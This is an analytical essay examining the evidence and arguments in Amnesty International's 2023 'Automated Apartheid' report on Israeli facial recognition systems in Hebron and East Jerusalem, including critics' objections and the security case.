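# Amnesty International's "Automated Apartheid" report on facial recognition in the occupied West Bank

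## The report, its setting and how it was researched

Amnesty International, a human rights organisation based in London, published *Automated Apartheid* on 2 May 2023. The report is about 80 pages long and covers Israel's use of facial recognition on Palestinians in Hebron and East Jerusalem, in the occupied West Bank. Its central claim is that facial recognition gives the Israeli authorities a new way to control where Palestinians can go, and so helps to maintain a system of apartheid. It also describes Red Wolf, a system that scans Palestinians' faces at army checkpoints in Hebron. Amnesty said nobody had reported the system before.

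### Hebron and East Jerusalem

Israel captured the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, in 1967. It annexed East Jerusalem, a step few other states recognise, and its ordinary police force keeps order there. In the rest of the West Bank, the Israeli army holds overall control, although a Palestinian Authority has run civil affairs in the main towns since the 1990s. Israeli citizens have settled in both areas. Amnesty, like most governments and UN bodies, regards the settlements as illegal because the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power from settling its own civilians in occupied land. Israel says the land is disputed rather than occupied. Amnesty chose Hebron and East Jerusalem largely because they are the only two cities in the occupied territories with settlements inside the urban area.

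The settlers are also the reason Hebron is divided. Israel's army did not withdraw from the city after the Oslo agreement of 1995, because settlers still lived there, and in 1997 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization split it in two. The Palestinian Authority took over H1, which makes up 80% of Hebron according to *Israel/OPT* (2023), Amnesty International's press release for the report. Israel kept full control of H2, which includes the Old City and was once the commercial and cultural centre. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 settlers live in H2 today, the settlers in at least seven enclaves. Published estimates of the number of settlers range from 700 to 1,000.

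Movement inside H2 became much harder in 2015. During a wave of actual, attempted and alleged stabbings of soldiers and settlers by Palestinians, Israel declared most of H2 a closed military zone and barred Palestinians it had not registered as residents. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, counted 21 permanently staffed checkpoints there in 2019, six of which had turnstiles, metal detectors and facial recognition. Settlers travel on other roads and do not have to use the checkpoints.

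Amnesty concentrated on Checkpoint 56, which stands on Shuhada Street between H2 and the Palestinian-run side of the city. Its researchers counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors on the structure. Many residents of Tel Rumeida, the neighbourhood just behind the checkpoint, have to pass through it to reach work, school, a doctor or relatives. Part of Shuhada Street is closed to Palestinians, and OCHA calculated that the detour turns a walk of 100 to 200 metres into one of about three kilometres.

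In East Jerusalem, the cameras have a different operator, the Israeli police, who run a network in the Old City called Mabat 2000. Amnesty's interest in it grew after May 2021, when Palestinians protested against the planned eviction of seven families from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood and the police put the protests down by force. Researchers working in the Old City told Amnesty that the number of cameras had risen sharply since then, especially in Palestinian residential districts such as Silwan.

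### Two uses of facial recognition, and two campaigns

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of measurements that it can compare with those of other pictures. One-to-one recognition, or authentication, checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the photograph in their passport. One-to-many recognition, or identification, compares a face with a whole database to find out who the person is. This only works if the person's face is already in the database, but the operator can enrol people using pictures taken without their knowledge.

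Amnesty wants a worldwide ban on one-to-many recognition and left one-to-one recognition out of the report. It argues that a camera looking for one wanted person has to scan everyone who walks past, without grounds for suspecting them. Amnesty considers this mass surveillance, which it holds can never be a proportionate interference with privacy, even with better accuracy or tighter rules. The objection does not apply to a passport gate, which compares the traveller only with the document they present.

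The report belongs to two Amnesty campaigns. One, Ban the Scan, seeks a ban on facial recognition for identification and had already produced research on New York and India. The other followed a long February 2022 report, which concluded that Israel's treatment of Palestinians amounts to apartheid. Amnesty had therefore settled its two main premises before its researchers reached Hebron. In 2021 it had joined more than 170 organisations in calling for a ban, and it published the apartheid finding three months before the fieldwork. The research could still establish facts about which systems operate in the two cities, whom they are used on and how they affect daily life, and a reader who rejects both premises can still use those findings.

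The first campaign also shaped what Amnesty chose to study. The army runs another "smart" system in Hebron, which uses sensors to detect unusual movements and objects and alerts soldiers to them. Amnesty mentions this system but does not examine it at length, because the campaign is about facial recognition.

### How Amnesty did the research

Research began with a desk review from October 2021 to March 2022. Researchers read company brochures, government budgets, court decisions and earlier reports by journalists and non-governmental organisations, and used what they found to choose the two cities. Early in 2022 Amnesty set up an advisory committee of about half a dozen academics, lawyers, campaigners and activists, who helped to frame the research questions and find witnesses.

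Amnesty then did fieldwork in May and June 2022. It interviewed 21 people aged between 25 and 55, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem, including residents, activists, students and local experts. It gave the Palestinian interviewees pseudonyms for their protection. Some follow-up conversations took place as late as February 2023. Amnesty sought out these people because they lived under the cameras, and several campaigned against the settlements. Their interviews are good evidence of what happens to people at a checkpoint and how they change their habits, but cannot show how often a scan leads to a refusal or how common any experience is among 33,000 residents. The evidence from Hebron is especially thin, because the four H2 residents whom Amnesty quotes by pseudonym (Safaa, Hamad, Eyad and Ahmed) all spoke to its researchers on one day, 7 May 2022.

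Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation of army veterans that collects testimonies about service in the occupied territories, gave Amnesty access to accounts by military personnel, including a commander and two officers who had served in early 2022. Amnesty also used testimonies the group had already published, and interviewed a former soldier on the group's staff.

In East Jerusalem the researchers could survey the cameras in person. In May 2022 they walked two routes with a 360-degree camera that recorded their position by GPS. The first ran from Sheikh Jarrah to Damascus Gate, the main entrance to the Old City for many Palestinians, and the second from there through the Old City to the Armenian Quarter. Amnesty estimated that there were one or two cameras for every five metres walked. It also gave the area covered as ten square kilometres. That is hard to reconcile with two walks,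 since the first was about two kilometres long and the entire Old City measures less than one square kilometre. The density is best read as a figure for the streets on the route. NGO Monitor's *Amnesty’s War on Israel Joins Its War on Technology* also complains that the tour of the Old City was "quite limited" and that the Jewish Quarter has the same technology. Amnesty published no camera counts for each quarter that would address this complaint.

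Amnesty had better camera data for Silwan, just south of the Old City. A surveillance research project at Tampere University in Finland had surveyed parts of the district repeatedly between 2021 and early 2023. Its researchers walked the main roads and alleys, photographed each camera close up and in its surroundings, and marked its position and direction on a satellite map. They recorded the maker and the probable owner where they could, since police and settlers both put up cameras there.

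Amnesty's Digital Verification Corps, which checks footage from social media, authenticated 39 videos of Israeli forces stopping or detaining Palestinians in East Jerusalem. In 15 of them, surveillance technology (tablets, helmet cameras or body cameras) appeared to play a part in a detention. In one clip from 11 May 2022, an officer with a tablet has a man take off his cap, which is consistent with a face scan. Body cameras may only record, so not all 15 videos necessarily show facial recognition. None of the videos is from Hebron. Amnesty also interviewed five international experts on biometric surveillance, including its earlier forms in apartheid South Africa.

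### What the researchers could not do

The most serious gap in the research is technical, because nobody at Amnesty examined the software. "We could not interrogate the software up close for access reasons or security reasons," Amnesty said in an interview in +972 Magazine (Kawash, 2023, *‘The system learns to recognize you’*). Everything the report says about how Red Wolf works internally is therefore second-hand. Amnesty had no error rates, database size figures or technical documents.

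Fear for its staff's safety also kept Amnesty from repeating the camera survey in Hebron. Researchers there made observations and took phone pictures where they could. As a result, the report's systematic camera counts come from Jerusalem, although Red Wolf, its headline subject, is in Hebron.

Amnesty did not study the rest of the West Bank, Gaza or Israel, or the private security firms that increasingly run Israeli checkpoints. Because it did no fieldwork inside Israel, it had no measurements of its own to compare the treatment of Palestinians in the two cities with that of people in, say, Tel Aviv. Its case for unequal treatment therefore rests mainly on a comparison within the occupied territories, where Palestinians must pass through checkpoints that settlers do not have to use.

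### The late letter to Israel

Amnesty decided at the outset not to approach Israeli officials during the research, citing the sensitivity of the subject, the risk of leaks and the risk to its researchers. These concerns were plausible, since the researchers had to enter the area that the army controls and soldiers' accounts were part of the evidence.

On 19 April 2023, 13 days before publication, Amnesty wrote to the Israeli state offering a right of reply, and it had received no answer when the report came out. The main fieldwork had ended the previous summer, so secrecy during fieldwork does not explain the short notice. The companies whose cameras Amnesty identified had more time. Amnesty first wrote to the Dutch firm TKH Security on 25 January 2023 and wrote to China's Hikvision on 24 February, although TKH did not see the findings until 24 April.

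Only the army and the police know how these systems work. An early list of written questions would have put specific claims to them, such as whether a person missing from the database can go home or how long the army keeps a face on file, though Israel might well have stayed silent even with three months' notice. The report draws on official Israeli accounts only through material that was already public, such as a 2020 article on the army's website about its new operations room in Hebron. The final editing was hasty. In June 2024, a copy of the report on the website of Amnesty's US section still contained two internal notes, including an editor's request for "the most up to date numbers" for the settlers.

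### How far the report depends on Breaking the Silence

NGO Monitor, an Israeli organisation that criticises human rights groups' work on Israel, objects to the report's sourcing. It calls the report "in many ways, a joint report" with Breaking the Silence and describes the soldiers' testimonies as ideological. It adds that Breaking the Silence shares in a €400,000 European Union grant for a project called "Always Watching", whose stated aim is to protect rights that Israeli state actors violate through digital surveillance. By this argument, Breaking the Silence had reached its conclusion before it collected the evidence.

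In the report's acknowledgements, Amnesty International includes Breaking the Silence among the members and advisers it thanks for guiding the research, which suggests that the group helped to shape the inquiry as well as supplying witnesses. On its campaign website, Amnesty also thanks the group for exchanging research and data. The press release presents the soldiers' testimony as corroboration of Amnesty's findings. In the report's chapter on scope, however, Amnesty writes that Breaking the Silence's testimonies alerted it in November 2021 to facial recognition at Hebron's checkpoints, half a year before it interviewed anyone there. Elsewhere in the report, it dates the alert to the visit of May 2022. If the earlier date is right, the soldiers' testimony provided the initial lead, which residents later confirmed.

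According to the report, two other members of the military, unconnected with the commander who described Red Wolf, independently confirmed his account. All three had served in Hebron, and their agreement makes an error less likely. But their accounts all reached Amnesty through the same organisation, which had chosen whom to record and what to pass on, so the agreement cannot rule out a bias in that choice.

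Better support comes from people and organisations with no part in the arrangement. OCHA listed facial recognition at six checkpoints in H2 as of 2019, and B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, reported it there the same year. Amnesty's researchers saw the cameras, and residents and several aid workers told them that soldiers began summoning people to Checkpoint 56 in 2019 and photographing them several times. Safaa and Hamad said they had since passed without showing papers. Their accounts alone would prove little, because soldiers may recognise people who pass often, but they are consistent with the earlier photographing.

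The army's use of facial recognition at checkpoints in Hebron was on record before Amnesty began its research, so the objection does little to weaken that claim. "Joint report" also doesn't describe the research in East Jerusalem, where two thirds of the interviews took place and the evidence comes from residents, camera surveys, videos and published sources. The objection is strongest against the newest material. The name Red Wolf, the account of how soldiers teach the system to match a face to an identity card, and the competition between units to enter new names all come from testimony that Breaking the Silence collected. The grant is no reason to think that the soldiers invented any of it, but Amnesty offers no independent confirmation of these details.

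## What the surveillance systems do, and how strong the evidence is

Amnesty International describes four surveillance systems. Besides Red Wolf, the Israeli army runs a database called Wolf Pack and a phone app called Blue Wolf, and the police run the Mabat 2000 network in Jerusalem. The army does not discuss how its systems work. When the New York Times asked about facial recognition, the army said it could not refer to "operational and intelligence capabilities" (Satariano and Mozur, *Facial Recognition Powers ‘Automated Apartheid’ in Israel, Report Says*, 2023). Most of the detail therefore comes from soldiers who used the systems. Residents can describe what happens to them at a turnstile, but they cannot see the soldier's screen.

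### Wolf Pack

Wolf Pack became public knowledge in November 2021, when The Washington Post (2021) reported that the army had a profile of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank. Each profile included photographs, family history, education and a security rating. In May 2022 a former soldier on the staff of Breaking the Silence gave Amnesty a similar description, listing the person's name, address, relatives, photographs and whatever else is collected by the Civil Administration, the military body that handles civilian affairs in the West Bank. Amnesty reports that the profiles also include permits, licence plates and whether the person is wanted by the Israeli authorities. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, also has access to the information and shares control of it.

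Soldiers on patrol could not open the database. To check someone they had stopped, they had to phone an operations room, where an operator looked the person up and told them whether to release or arrest them. According to Breaking the Silence, the answer often took a very long time, and the soldiers held the person until it came.

All of this rests on soldiers' accounts. The Post's description of the profiles came from one former soldier with first-hand knowledge of Wolf Pack. It matches what Amnesty heard, but the two accounts are not fully independent, because all six soldiers the Post relied on had also given testimony to Breaking the Silence.

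### Blue Wolf

With the phone app, soldiers no longer had to call. A soldier told Breaking the Silence in 2021 that scanning a person's face, or the barcode on their identity card, brings up their record on the phone. The screen also flashes green if the person can go, yellow if the soldier should detain them and red if the soldier should arrest them. The Washington Post based this on accounts from five soldiers and a screenshot of the app. Simon (2021), reporting for the news agency AFP, added that if the app finds nothing, the soldier collects the person's details.

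Amnesty writes that Blue Wolf gives instant access to the information in Wolf Pack. But the Post's source said that the phones use a pared-down version of the database, and that the full version is available only on desktop computers in more secure places.

To fill the app's database, soldiers photographed people they had no reason to suspect. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that his patrols had orders to "collect ten faces". He would greet a passer-by, ask for an identity card, enter the number, and photograph the card and then the face. He said he photographed "everyone you see", but in practice he chose young men, and he photographed women's cards but not their faces. Soldiers in other units told the Post that they also photographed children, who tended to pose, and elderly people, who often resisted. One former soldier said that photographing people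 against their will was traumatic for him.

Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that the app ranked units by the number of faces they had captured, with a top score that appears to have been above 1,000 a week. A soldier in the Post's article put his unit's target at 1,500 or more. Units competed for prizes that included a night off. Haaretz's *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names* reported that commanders in the West Bank kept soldiers on checkpoint or guard duty at their posts until they met the quota. The figures differ, as one would expect from different units and periods, but in every case commanders measured soldiers by how many people they entered, and this is the best-supported claim about any of the army's systems.

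The army has acknowledged the Blue Wolf app in an instructional video and in a June 2021 recruitment brochure inviting soldiers to join a platoon that would turn them "into a Blue Wolf". In reply to the Post, the army referred to "routine security operations" and declined to go further. Amnesty accepts that Israeli forces have never officially confirmed that the app uses facial recognition.

The evidence that soldiers use the Blue Wolf app on night raids is weaker. On "intelligence mapping" raids, soldiers enter Palestinian homes to record the building and the people in it, without suspecting anyone there. In September 2021, B'Tselem published a film of soldiers lining up and photographing a family, including children. Amnesty presents Blue Wolf as a way to do this on a larger scale, but the film doesn't establish that the soldiers used it.

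Some Palestinians say that a face scan changes how soldiers treat them. In June 2022, an activist with Youth Against Settlements, a Hebron group, was guiding visitors through the city when a soldier stopped to talk to them. The activist says the soldier scanned his face with a phone, then handcuffed him, took him into an abandoned house and threatened to kill him. His account suggests that the soldier reacted to something on the phone, but nobody outside the army knows what the phone showed.

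### Red Wolf: passing through the checkpoint

The fullest description of Red Wolf comes from a soldier who commanded at a checkpoint in Hebron and whose testimony Breaking the Silence published (no. 820366). He does not say which checkpoint, but Amnesty uses his account to explain Checkpoint 56. If he is right, a Tel Rumeida resident on her way home would pass through as follows.

A Palestinian woman entering the checkpoint passes about ten cameras, which photograph her before she reaches the soldier. The software compares her face with the faces it has stored. If it finds a match, her face appears on the soldier's computer with a green light before she has shown any papers. The soldier does a security check and presses a button that releases the turnstile. If she walks past him without stopping, the turnstile stays shut and she has to come back.

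If the software does not recognize her face, the soldier takes her identity card and types in the number. Green again means that she can go through. Yellow means that the computer has not identified her, so the soldier phones a regional office of the Civil Administration for instructions. Red means that she is wanted, so the soldier locks the turnstile and calls for someone to collect her.

The soldier can then attach the cameras' photograph of her to her identity number, which soldiers call a "match". After enough matches, the software recognises her without the card. The army has then enrolled her in the system, possibly without her knowledge. Here too, the soldier's battalion held a competition for entering the most new names.

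He said facial recognition makes the process shorter "in theory". Red had never come up, he said, because wanted people knew of other ways around. He had never really had a yellow either and put it down to a computer bug. Almost everyone came up green, and he sent back people who had no identity card. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, told Satariano and Mozur that crossings stop when the technology fails.

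Satariano and Mozur, whose article credits Amnesty's report, explain the colours differently. They write that yellow means the soldier should stop the person for questioning, which is close to its meaning on the Blue Wolf app. Amnesty's own description of Red Wolf mentions only the green light. The soldier who used the checkpoint system is the better source on it, and he understood yellow to mean "unidentified, unknown, something like that".

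Shortly after Amnesty's report came out, Breaking the Silence released an interview with a reservist who had operated Red Wolf, and the New Israel Fund, one of its funders, published an English version. This is almost certainly another translation of testimony no. 820366, not further confirmation of it. The questions, their order and the answers are the same, down to the soldier's remark that wanted people are not stupid enough to use the checkpoint. Amnesty says two service members confirmed the commander's account but quotes neither, so the step-by-step description depends on one man's testimony. Residents can support only the part they saw, which is passing without papers.

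### When Red Wolf began

Amnesty International presents Red Wolf as a new system that witnesses encountered in 2022, and The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* repeated 2022 as the year its use began. However, a footnote in Amnesty's report dates testimony no. 820366 to 2020.

The earlier date is probably right. Breaking the Silence's catalogue lists the first sergeant who collected ten faces per patrol as serving in Hebron in 2020. He explained Blue Wolf by comparing it to Red Wolf, "the computer system". Amnesty also cites his testimony in its passage on Blue Wolf. He may be the checkpoint commander, since both had command duties and mentioned "matches" and a "Galaxy" phone. Ori Givati, the advocacy director of Breaking the Silence, also told Satariano and Mozur that the new systems came into use around 2020.

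Amnesty's claim to be first is correct for the name Red Wolf but not for what the system does, because The Washington Post had already reported in 2021 that cameras at Hebron's checkpoints helped soldiers identify Palestinians before they presented their cards. Amnesty interviewed residents in May 2022, perhaps two years after the soldier's service, and the army may have changed the software or the procedure in between, so the residents and the soldier may be describing different versions of the system.

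### How automatic is a refusal?

Amnesty's wording is inconsistent about what happens to people the system does not recognise. "Automated Apartheid" says the system "may deny them entry", but Amnesty's press release says a person with no entry in the database "will be denied passage".

The press release goes beyond the evidence. In the checkpoint commander's account, the computer shows a colour and a soldier does everything else, including opening the turnstile. If the system doesn't recognise someone, the soldier makes a phone call. The commander says he did turn people back, but because they had no identity card. Turning away everyone the software doesn't recognise would also interfere with its training, because people have to pass through repeatedly before it recognises them.

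Eyad, a resident of H2, told Amnesty that soldiers can stop people on their way home by saying "that your name is not in the database as simple as that". Amnesty takes this as a sign that soldiers use facial recognition to keep residents out, but his account does not show that a failed face scan causes the refusal. If the software fails to recognise someone whose identity number is on record, the soldier can type in the number and let them through. Eyad seems to have meant people whose names are missing from the records altogether. He spoke of names rather than faces, and the army began to admit only registered residents to most of H2 in 2015, several years before residents say it started to record their faces. A soldier with a printed list could have given the same answer. The problem is serious whatever the technology, because the person at the turnstile has no way to correct the record.

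Humanitarian workers and residents described a clearer link between facial recognition and being refused passage. They told Amnesty that people who would not let soldiers photograph them in 2019 lost access to their homes in H2. In that case, soldiers or their commanders decided to deny access, and they did so to force people to enrol.

Amnesty's argument about discretion is stronger. Ahmed and Hamad, two of the residents it interviewed, recalled that soldiers used to let people pass if they vaguely recognised them or didn't care much. A soldier with a coloured light in front of him has less reason to do that. If crossings stop whenever the system fails, as Amro says, soldiers rely on it heavily, and their decisions may amount to little more than following the screen. How often soldiers overrule the computer is unknown. Five people told Amnesty they suspected facial recognition determined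 whether they could pass, and Amnesty concluded from this only that decisions "could be" automatic. The soldiers' testimony supports calling the identification automatic, but not the refusal.

### Are the databases connected?

If Red Wolf draws on the army's other records, a photograph or note that a soldier adds on the street could affect whether someone gets home. Amnesty states that Red Wolf "is connected with other larger databases", but a few paragraphs later it finds only "a high likelihood" of a connection with Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf. Its reasoning supports the weaker wording. Amnesty infers the link because Wolf Pack and the Blue Wolf photographs appear to be the main up-to-date sources on Palestinians, and because Red Wolf appears to bring up similar information.

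The soldiers' testimonies contain better evidence than this inference. The checkpoint commander told Breaking the Silence that Red Wolf shows red for a wanted person. Soldiers who only match faces to cards could not produce a list of wanted people, so the list must come from somewhere else. If the first sergeant understood the system correctly, data also moves the other way, because photographs from the checkpoints reach the Blue Wolf phone app. He told Breaking the Silence that soldiers looked up a man's photograph on Blue Wolf before arresting him, and sometimes found none because the man had not gone through any checkpoints or in front of any cameras.

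The systems therefore very likely exchange data, but they may not form one live network. The army could instead copy a list of wanted people to the checkpoint computers from time to time and collect the new photographs later. The pared-down database on the phones shows that the army does not give every device access to all the data. If the connection were live, an entry that a patrol made in the morning could cause someone to be stopped at the turnstile that afternoon, but no testimony describes this happening.

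### Mabat 2000

The police system in Jerusalem is much older, and some of its growth can be traced in government budgets. Shortly before 2000 the police set out to put cameras in as many of the Old City's streets and alleys as possible. In 2014 the government approved a plan for Jerusalem that included more cameras, and 48.9 million shekels (about $13.6 million) went to camera equipment in 2015. Amnesty reports that the authorities began planning in 2017 to add facial recognition, object recognition and watchlists. Who Profits, a research centre that tracks companies' involvement in the occupation, reported a further 400 million shekels for the system in 2018. By 2022, according to the centre, 400 cameras in the Old City were sending live pictures to a police control room around the clock.

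The size of the whole network is less clear. In 2020 the Jerusalem municipality confirmed that it had 1,000 cameras, 100 of which fed servers that could analyse the pictures. It said they were for managing public space and transport. Amnesty later says that Mabat 2000 itself has at least 1,000 cameras, but refers to thousands in its British press release.

"Automated Apartheid" calls Mabat 2000 a "vast facial recognition system" in its summary, but only "capable of" facial recognition in its glossary. The evidence for actual use is indirect. A police commander claimed a 95% identification rate in 2015, two years before the plans to add facial recognition, so he may have meant something other than matching faces. Sara, a resident of Silwan, said a police commander had addressed her brother by his full name in the street, though her brother did not know him. Jawad Siyam, who directs the Wadi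 Hilweh Information Centre in Silwan, said police often leave protesters alone and arrest them days later, after identifying their faces. Facial recognition could explain both accounts, but so could officers who watch recordings and know the neighbourhood. The evidence that police monitor the Old City live is strong, but their use of facial recognition there is inferred from the upgrade plans and the equipment's capabilities.

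The best figures for the growth in cameras come from Wadi Hilweh, a part of Silwan that contains the City of David settlement and archaeological site. The Israeli group Peace Now counted 60 cameras there in 2008. Ariel Caine, a researcher on the Tampere University project, counted 243 in December 2022, about four times as many. Siyam told Amnesty that there were "over 500", and Amnesty prints both numbers without reconciling them. Caine's figure is safer because it comes from the project's camera-by-camera survey, though it could be too low if settlers have cameras inside compounds that aren't visible from the street. The comparison with 2008 is rougher because different groups did the two counts.

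These figures include settlers' cameras as well as police cameras, so they do not measure Mabat 2000 alone. Siyam says the police can get recordings from both, and that a court used such footage in a case against him in 2011. The counts support the claim that Wadi Hilweh has far more cameras than before, but not the claim that software identifies everyone who passes them.

### How far the systems have spread

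Soldiers used Blue Wolf well beyond Hebron. Units across the West Bank competed for the app's prizes, according to The Washington Post. One published testimony from 2021 describes soldiers at the Gush Etzion junction, between Hebron and Bethlehem, pointing their weapons at Palestinians because the soldiers had no device to identify them. A related app, White Wolf, which the army acknowledged in 2019, lets security volunteers at settlements scan the identity cards of Palestinians who come to work there.

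The evidence for Red Wolf is limited to Hebron. The New Israel Fund wrote that the army uses it in Hebron "and elsewhere in the West Bank", but Amnesty's research covered no other West Bank checkpoints outside East Jerusalem. In 2019 the army also introduced face scanners at the main crossings from the West Bank into Israel, under a separate programme that it announced publicly. Travellers there scan an identity card and their face, and the system checks whether they have a permit to enter.

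One former soldier told the Post that the big push to photograph people for Blue Wolf had slowed by late 2021, although troops still used the app to identify them. In February 2023 the Youth Against Settlements activist told Amnesty that every soldier now had facial recognition on his phone. Israeli press reports from November and December 2022 describe Mabat 2000 as still operating. All these accounts predate the war that began in October 2023, so they don't show whether the army still runs Red Wolf in the form the soldier described, or has since extended it to other towns.

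## Apartheid or security: the argument over what the systems are for

Amnesty International claims that Israel already maintains a regime of apartheid over Palestinians, and that facial recognition makes the regime easier to enforce. It does not argue that scanning a face is in itself an act of apartheid. It also makes a privacy argument that applies to facial recognition in any country. The army's defenders reply that the systems exist to prevent attacks and that other states use the same technology.

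### The apartheid argument, step by step

Amnesty starts from the legal definition of apartheid. The word was the name of South Africa's policy of racial segregation, and it is also a crime against humanity under the 1973 Apartheid Convention and the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. As Amnesty reads these treaties, people commit the crime when they carry out certain inhuman acts within an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically oppresses and dominates another, and do so in order to keep that regime in place. The acts include killing, torture, forcible transfer and the denial of basic rights. The Apartheid Convention lists freedom of movement among those rights, so restricting movement at a checkpoint can fall within the definition.

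Israel has joined neither treaty. Amnesty argues that the prohibition still binds it as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel did ratify the UN convention against racial discrimination (CERD) in 1979, and Article 3 obliges states to prevent and eradicate racial segregation and apartheid.

"Automated Apartheid" also relies on Amnesty's February 2022 finding that Israel maintains an apartheid regime wherever it controls Palestinians' rights: in Israel, in the occupied territories, and over refugees it does not allow to return. Amnesty based that finding on the division of Palestinians into separate areas with different legal statuses, the seizure of their land, and limits on their movement, nationality and political participation. The 2023 report does not prove the finding again. Its interviews with 21 people in two cities could not have done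 so, because the finding concerns the treatment of millions of people over decades. A reader who rejects the finding has no reason to accept the 2023 report's title, even if its account of the checkpoints is accurate.

Amnesty says that the databases behind Wolf Pack, Blue Wolf and Red Wolf hold only Palestinians' data, and that Palestinians are the only residents of Hebron's H2 area who have to use the checkpoints. The army's statement on the report does not dispute either point.

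The fourth premise is that security does not justify this treatment. Amnesty concedes that some Israeli policies may have had legitimate security aims, but says Israel has carried them out in a grossly disproportionate and discriminatory way. It says other policies, including closed military zones, have no reasonable basis in security. This premise matters because the definition of apartheid requires an intention to maintain the regime, and Amnesty infers that intention largely because it finds the security explanation inadequate.

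"Automated Apartheid" concludes that the tools "contribute to the commission of prohibited acts" by making the physical restrictions more permanent and adding to pressures that push Palestinians out of areas Israel wants. For the second claim, it relies on residents such as Sara in Silwan, who said that a camera tower near her home forced her family to stay fully dressed indoors. Jawad Siyam told Amnesty that the cameras, the police and the settlers' guards had one aim, to make life in Silwan unbearable. Sara's account is good evidence of the pressure, but Siyam is inferring the motive, and an official could have put up the same tower to watch a street where protesters and police often clash.

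### The argument from privacy

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has ratified, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Amnesty applies a three-part test to decide what is arbitrary or unlawful:

1. **Legality.** A public and precise law must authorise the surveillance and provide safeguards, such as oversight by judges.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The surveillance must serve a purpose such as national security or public order.
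3. **Necessity and proportionality.** No less intrusive measure would achieve the aim, and the harm must not outweigh the benefit.

Human rights law requires surveillance to have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Surveillance that discriminates is unlawful even if it meets these requirements. Amnesty holds that one-to-many facial recognition is mass surveillance and therefore always fails the third requirement. That argument would also rule out the same software in London or New York, and it doesn't depend on a finding that Israel practises apartheid.

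The blanket rule is Amnesty's own position, and a reader can accept the test without accepting the rule. Two UN experts whom Amnesty cites were more cautious. David Kaye called for a moratorium on surveillance technology, and Tendayi Achiume wrote that some technologies may need to be banned outright until states can reduce the risks. Under their approach, a government could still try to show that a particular system passes the test.

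### The security case

The Israeli army told Satariano and Mozur that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations" and makes "significant efforts to minimize harm to the Palestinian population's routine activity". It would not discuss facial recognition, so it neither confirmed nor denied that Red Wolf exists, and it did not say what threat the system is meant to meet. The Times of Israel published the same statement and noted that Israel denies all accusations of apartheid. When Blue Wolf became public, Israel Hayom (2021) reported that the military saw it as a further step against terrorism.

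NGO Monitor accuses Amnesty of erasing terrorism from the story and argues that the cameras are where the danger is. Palestinians have carried out scores of attacks on Israeli civilians and security forces at Damascus Gate, elsewhere in and around the Old City, and in H2. NGO Monitor counts 38 people killed in these areas since 2015. The Old City is also a target because it is Israel's main tourist attraction. NGO Monitor adds that the technology makes security checks more efficient and less onerous for the people being checked.

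Its other points are about equal treatment. The same technology covers the Jewish Quarter and the plaza in front of the Western Wall, where Jews pray, and Israel also uses facial recognition in the centre of the country and at the port of Ashdod. In the United States, 20 federal agencies reported in 2021 that they owned or used such systems. Airports in several European countries have them, and British police scan crowds for people wanted for serious crimes. In a column that Daily Alert (2023) summarised, Ira Stoll similarly complained that the New York Times held Israel to a different standard from every other government.

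"Erasing" is too strong, since Amnesty mentions the stabbings of 2015 and accepts that every state must protect people under its control from violence. But the attacks are real and recent. In the first four months of 2023, according to Satariano and Mozur, Palestinian attackers killed 19 Israelis, while Israeli forces killed at least 100 Palestinians, many of them in gunfights during arrest raids. NGO Monitor's figure is a reason to guard these places, but it doesn't show that facial recognition reduced the killing, because it is a single total for both cities and doesn't compare the years before and after the cameras were installed.

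### Necessary and proportionate?

The army's silence is a problem under the first part of the privacy test. People should be able to learn from published law when soldiers may record their faces, who can see the record and how long the army keeps it. The Youth Against Settlements activist told Amnesty that he did not know what soldiers had access to or what they might use against him. An army can have good reasons to hide where its sensors are, but those reasons do not apply to its rules on enrolment and deletion. Amnesty makes surprisingly little of this and bases its privacy conclusion on necessity and proportionality.

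Amnesty argues that the army watches Palestinians in H2 to protect the settlers, and that because the settlers are there illegally, their security cannot justify the interference with Palestinians' rights. The obvious objection is that people do not lose their right to life by living somewhere unlawfully. Amnesty, which recommends that Israel move the settlers out, would answer that Israel should do that instead of restricting Palestinians.

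The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* took a similar but narrower position. The UN's highest court held that Israel cannot justify treating Palestinians differently by invoking the protection of settlers and settlements. Israel can still protect settlers in other ways, such as restricting the settlers themselves. The Court also held that restricting all Palestinians solely because they are Palestinian is disproportionate to any legitimate aim. To pick out a wanted man, Red Wolf requires all his neighbours to stop and be scanned, but not settlers, although a defender could say that telling him from his neighbours is the opposite of restricting all Palestinians.

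Amnesty's argument about aims is weaker in Jerusalem. Many of the people cameras protect in the Old City are Palestinian residents, tourists and worshippers, not settlers. Amnesty calls the surveillance there illegitimate because the annexation of East Jerusalem was illegal. But the law of occupation obliges Israel to keep public order in territory it holds, and an unlawful annexation does not remove that duty. The scale of the surveillance is a stronger objection in the Old City.

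Whether facial recognition is necessary depends on what it adds to the other checks. The main checkpoints in H2 already have metal detectors, which can find a knife on a person whom no database lists as dangerous. A face scan can pick out someone the army is looking for, but according to the Red Wolf soldier, wanted people stayed away from the checkpoint. That could mean the system deters them or that it is easy to get round. A large database might also help investigators identify an attacker afterwards, which is probably the best security argument for enrolling people whom nobody suspects. The Blue Wolf quotas are harder to explain this way, because they rewarded numbers alone. Amnesty cites Breaking the Silence as saying that commanders also wanted patrols to demonstrate their presence, which is a common way to deter attacks but doesn't require soldiers to keep anyone's photograph.

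NGO Monitor's claim that the checks are less onerous depends on what they are compared with. A face scan is quicker than waiting for a soldier to type in an identity number. Amnesty compares the scan with having no routine check, because it wants Israel to restrict movement only in response to a specific threat. Both can be right, because faster checks shorten waits and also make it easier for the army to keep a checkpoint operating for decades.

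### A passport gate and a checkpoint on the way home

NGO Monitor calls Amnesty's demand to end facial recognition at checkpoints absurd, because Palestinians entering Israel would have to identify themselves at the border even if they had their own state. This is a good argument about crossings from the West Bank into Israel, since states may control who enters. Amnesty's report also does not cover one-to-one recognition, in which a machine only compares a traveller's face with his card.

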